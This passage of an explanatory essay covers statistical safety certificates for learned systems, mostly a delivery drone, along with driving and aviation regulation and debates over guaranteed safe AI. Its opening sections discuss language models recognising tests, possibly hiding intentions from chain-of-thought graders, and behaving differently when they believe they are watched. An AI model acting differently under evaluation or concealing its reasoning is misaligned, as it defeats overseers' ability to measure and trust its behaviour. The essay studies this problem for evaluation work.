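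Some graders also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Outside auditors usually can't see it. In the WildChat test, withholding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues warn that future models might reason less legibly or hide their intentions, and the graders would then miss more.

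### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested, whereas a drone can't tell a simulated gust from a real one and fly more carefully in response. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In conventional tests of alignment, the model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

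Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations that it takes for real, and never in one that it takes for a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

In real use, where it mistakes 5% of conversations for tests, the rate is 0.00095, which is 95 times higher.

This is an extreme case, since models do not always act on what they notice. But OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

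The simulator gap therefore depends on the model under test, as it depended on the controller for SIMPLER's robot arms, and the next model may be better at spotting tests. Safety training can also widen the gap. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker says that in a study of OpenAI's o3, some of the alignment training at least doubled the model's awareness of being evaluated.

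Replayed conversations are the best available remedy, because they contain few of the cues that let a model recognize conventional tests. But the nearly equal rates of 5.1% and 5.4% are averages for one model in ordinary chat, so they do not rule out a difference in the few conversations where serious harm is possible. A more capable model might notice that the earlier answers in a conversation are not in its own style, or that a simulated tool responds oddly. Replaying conversations from before a model's release also cannot reveal misbehavior that occurs only in response to a later event.

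## What decisions can such a certificate justify?

Whether to fly the drone depends on the consequences of a failure as well as the 0.001 bound on its probability. A failed landing on a fenced test field might cost $5,000 in repairs, so the expected loss is at most $5 per landing, and a company can decide for itself whether the flight is worth that. A failed landing in a crowded square could kill someone, so a regulator would also want to know how often leaving the corridor leads to an injury, how many landings the company plans, and how far to trust the evidence.

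Engineers combine these matters in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument consists of claims, evidence for them, and reasoning that connects the two. The certificate is evidence for one of several claims.

### The bound and its premises

Suppose a firm wants its drones to deliver parcels to rooftops in one city, with 10,000 landings a year, and claims that they will injure at most one bystander in ten years. At a failure probability of 0.001, up to 100 of the 100,000 landings would leave the corridor. The claim then holds only if at most one in 100 of these failures injures someone and landings inside the corridor injure nobody. The certificate supports neither condition, so the firm would need crash tests and counts of people on the roofs.

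The bound also depends on premises that more simulated runs cannot support:

- The specification captures the harm. Engineers argue this with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the system could hurt someone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that all meet their own requirements, and that analysts often miss these by drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly.
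- The operating domain is right. Weather records and surveys of roofs can support this.
- The simulator is credible, which takes comparisons with real flights.
- The drone in service is the one that the engineers tested.

Doubt about these premises can easily outweigh the bound. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that all of them hold, and expects the drone to fail in 5% of its landings if one does not. Taking the bound at face value, the overall failure probability is

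0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0035

Ten times as much simulation might cut the bound to 0.0001, but the total would fall only to 0.0026. Halving the doubt about the premises instead would lower the total to 0.0022, so a month may be better spent checking the simulator than running more simulations.

### What driving regulators ask of simulation

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law.

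The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

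Neither text sets a failure probability that a manufacturer must meet. Both require a safety case, reviewed by an authority or assessor, and a demonstration that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template's performance requirements are qualitative; for example, the system "shall not cause a collision". The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore submit a certificate as evidence, but would have to argue that the bound is low enough.

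Simulation counts as evidence alongside track and road tests if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the binding regulation as requiring that virtual, track and road tests together give sufficient "coverage" of the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. Coverage also differs from a bound on failure probability. An engineer who simulates one landing in each of 3,000 combinations of wind, light and roof covers the conditions well, but cannot apply the binomial bound, because rare combinations make up far more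 of the test than of real use. Conversely, 3,000 landings drawn at the frequencies of real use may include none in fog.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, and an annex sets out how to judge a simulator. The original text lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain. The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

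Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses how to measure agreement between simulated and real results and what tolerance to allow, and must justify both choices. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate how much it could make the results vary, and add safety margins to match. This resembles adding the simulator gap to the bound, although the regulation does not require a confidence level.

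The scenarios used to validate the simulator must be enough to establish that it will perform the same way in scenarios outside that set. Meeting this requirement seems impossible by testing alone. The robot arm experiments in SIMPLER showed that a simulator can be accurate for one controller and badly wrong for another in the same scene, so an argument from physics is needed as well as data.

A footnote in the 2022 regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Supporting that limit at 95% confidence from road data would take 30 million hours without a death. A 2026 amendment by the European Commission changed the annex on assessment and added specifications for automated parking.

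### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its non-binding guidance on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and give quantified bounds on how well a trained model will perform on new data. The guidance covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left more autonomous systems, such as a drone that lands without supervision, for later. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

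### Fixing the limit before measuring

Levy and Perl argue in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026) that the major AI laws require developers to show acceptable risk without defining it or providing a way to measure it. (The footnote on deaths per hour is a partial exception for one kind of machine.) They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the *input domain*, the range of variation in inputs that the system must handle. The developer would then use a statistical tool to compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was within the limit.

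The tool, called gRoMA, needs no access to the inside of the network. For a car's emergency brake that must recognise pedestrians, it works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many random changes to each image, such as added glare or noise, up to a fixed size.
3. For each changed image, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
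4. Check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a random change makes the network misclassify the image.
5. Average these probabilities over all the images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality for sampling error.

Separating the two stages is a good idea because engineers can measure a failure rate but have no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept. Also, a developer who sets the limit after seeing the result can always pass. However, the tool does not supply the bound a regulator needs.

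In the braking example, Levy and Perl set the limit at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, while the tool estimates the probability of an error per changed image. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second takes 72,000 an hour, so keeping the sum of their error rates within the limit would require a rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Even then, the error rate per image would not determine how often the car crashes. The tool also starts from images that the network gets right, so if the network misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary pictures, the bound does not include those misses.

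The fitted curve can also miss rare failures. Suppose that one glare pattern in 100,000 fools the network. A sample of 1,000 changes has a 99% chance of missing it, the sampled confidences may look normally distributed, and the curve could give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a narrow weakness would falsely certify an unsafe system. They also exclude deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and their formal guarantee fails if the confidences are not normally distributed, as often happens when typing errors are added to a language model's input. In one such test, the tool estimated a failure rate of 6.06% when the true rate was 6.16%. The estimate is close but too low, and an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times the limit for the brake.

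The margin in the last step makes the 10⁻⁹ limit unreachable in any case. For 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not calculate it themselves. Their case study reports no measured failure rate.

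None of this counts against the first stage. An authority could set a limit of 0.001 per landing and specify a distribution of wind, light and roofs, and a developer could respond with a binomial bound on whole landings. The limit and the bound would then both be per landing, and the main dispute would be over whether the simulator is credible.

### The case for stronger guarantees

Some researchers want to extend certificates from drones and brakes to the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

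They argue that testing cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations, which is unacceptable when a single failure could be catastrophic. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on this idea, with Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was for AI to help experts write the models and proofs for well-defined tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid.

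The drone's barrier certificate is a small example of the framework. The equations of flight are the world model, the corridor is the specification, and the program that checks the barrier is the verifier. Such proofs are difficult even for simple systems. One took 94 minutes to certify a car over five steps, even though it described the car's state with only three numbers.

Critics mostly doubt the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps to make a pathogen or manipulates a population, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely. Better theorem-proving would not help, because a proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. Specifications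 can also be hard to state precisely. A program can check whether the shop's assistant revealed an address, but hardly anyone claims to have a formula for "does not harm the customer".

The best reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of precise. An engineer who cannot predict the wind can allow for any wind up to 15 metres per second and prove that the system is safe in all such winds. Where experts disagree, the verifier can require safety under every plausible hypothesis, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. The system will then refuse many useful actions. Defenders can add that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, and that reviewers can at least find the wrong ones when the model is written down.

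Allowing every possible value of an input works well for quantities that somebody thought to include, but a model that allows every possible wind may still omit the low sun. Such omissions are probably few for a power grid, because engineers have had a century to find out what matters, but they could account for most of the risk from an AI that talks to millions of people.

### Trusting the learned part less

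Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and instead recommend *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not cause an accident. They argue that engineers can be very confident in a component only if they understand how it works as well as test it, and that nobody understands learned components well enough. They would therefore surround these components with simpler systems that engineers do understand.

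For the drone, a radio beacon on the pad could measure its position, and a short conventional program could make it climb away whenever it strays beyond 1.5 metres. The failure probability is then

P( controller goes wrong ) × P( guard fails, given that the controller went wrong )

If the controller goes wrong in one landing in 1,000, and the guard fails in one in 100 of those cases, the drone leaves its corridor in one landing in 100,000. The main advantage of this strategy is that the bound on the learned controller can stay modest.

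The second factor is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose that one in ten controller failures is caused by a gust so strong that the drone cannot climb away either. The guard then fails in about 11% of controller failures, and the overall probability rises to 0.00011, eleven times higher. Testing the guard on actual controller failures would reveal this. But showing that it fails at most once in 100 times requires about 300 such failures. At one failure per 1,000 landings, that means 300,000 landings, as many as certifying the whole drone directly at 0.00001 would need. The guard saves testing only because engineers can understand it well enough to argue that it works whatever caused the controller to fail.

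Many guards also need to perceive their surroundings. A beacon can locate the drone but not a child on the roof, and recognising a child takes another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and see a spectrum between minimising trust in learned parts and improving those parts. For guards that must use machine learning, they suggest measures such as diverse designs and very narrowly defined operating domains.

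Supporters of guaranteed safety can fairly reply that a guard that enforces safe behaviour also needs a model of the world and a rule about what is safe, so the two camps differ over how much of the world to model. The drone's guard needs to model only a distance and a climb rate. There is no comparable limit on what a guard must model for an AI system that writes software or gives medical advice, and a capable system might find the gaps between the layers. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that recovering after a failure, one of their fallback strategies, does not directly apply where the harm is irreversible. Their overall approach seems clearly better for machines with a simple safe state, such as hovering or stopping. Where no such state exists, neither side has yet shown that it can deliver a low bound.

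### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate should lapse when one of its premises stops being true, most plainly when the system is retrained. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update, measured against the same limit and input domain. The 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation requires records of safety-relevant events to identify the software version running at the time, so an authority can count only the certified version's failures and hours. But a firm that updates its controller every month may never collect enough field data on any one version to check that version's bound.

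A change in the operating domain has the same effect, even if the drone doesn't change. The firm may start serving houses by the sea, or a developer may put up a glass tower next to a roof the drone already uses. A monitoring program can halt a flight when conditions are unfamiliar, but somebody also has to notice when these halts become common and ask whether the certificate still describes the drone's work.

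Field data can also contradict the bound directly. The European regulation requires manufacturers to report serious events without delay and to show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. It gives no numerical test for consistency, so an authority has to supply one.

### Three failures in 500 flights

Suppose that the engineers certified the drone at 0.001 per flight, with 95% confidence, after 3,000 simulated landings without a failure. In its first 500 real flights, it fails three times. If its failure probability were exactly 0.001, the expected number of failures would be 0.5, and the chance of three or more would be

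1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ − 500 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹ − 124,750 × 0.001² × 0.999⁴⁹⁸ = 1 − 0.606 − 0.303 − 0.076 ≈ 0.014

That is about one in 70. Since 0.001 is the highest value that the certificate allows, any lower one makes the result more surprising still:

| True failure probability | Chance of three or more failures in 500 flights |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 1.4% |
| 0.002 | 8% |
| 0.005 | 46% |
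| 0.01 | 88% |

Comparing the real landings with the simulated ones is more informative. If both kinds of landing failed equally often, whatever the rate, the chance that all three failures among the 3,500 landings would be among the 500 real ones is 0.3%. An inaccurate simulator is therefore a more plausible explanation than an unlucky sample of simulated runs.

How much this should change a regulator's view depends on what it believed before. Suppose it gave a 95% chance to a failure probability of 0.001 and a 5% chance to 0.005. Exactly three failures are 17 times as likely if the probability is 0.005, so the regulator should now consider the two values about equally probable. If it had started with only 80% confidence in the certificate, its confidence should now be 19%.

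Both calculations assume that the flights are independent. If all three failures came from one drone with a scratched lens, they are closer to a single event, and at the certified rate there is a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 flights. The regulator therefore needs the flight records as well as the failure count, to check whether the failures shared a cause.

The regulator should also choose its rule for raising an alarm before the flights begin. Among 100 designs with a true failure rate of 0.001 per flight, one or two will have three failures in their first 500 flights, and more will reach some similar threshold if the regulator keeps checking. With the betting method, a program can start with a wealth of 1, multiply it by 5 after each failure and by 0.995/0.999 after each success, and raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20. For a drone that meets its bound, the chance of a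 false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Under this rule, the alarm sounds if the third failure comes by flight 459, while a later third failure leaves the wealth below 20.

Suspending flights over people seems right even in that case, because waiting for stronger proof would mean waiting for more crashes. Meanwhile, the engineers can recreate the three landings in the simulator. If the simulated drone lands safely each time, the simulator is missing something. If it fails too, the simulator may be sound and the operating distribution wrong, with too few landings in the conditions that caused the failures. Until they know, the 500 real flights alone support a 95% upper bound no lower than 0.015, fifteen times the certified value.

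The firm may find that all three failures happened in low sun and offer to stop flying at dusk. That is probably a sensible restriction, but the remaining flights cannot certify the restricted drone. They contain no failures because the firm chose the restriction to exclude them, so certification requires new flights under the restriction.
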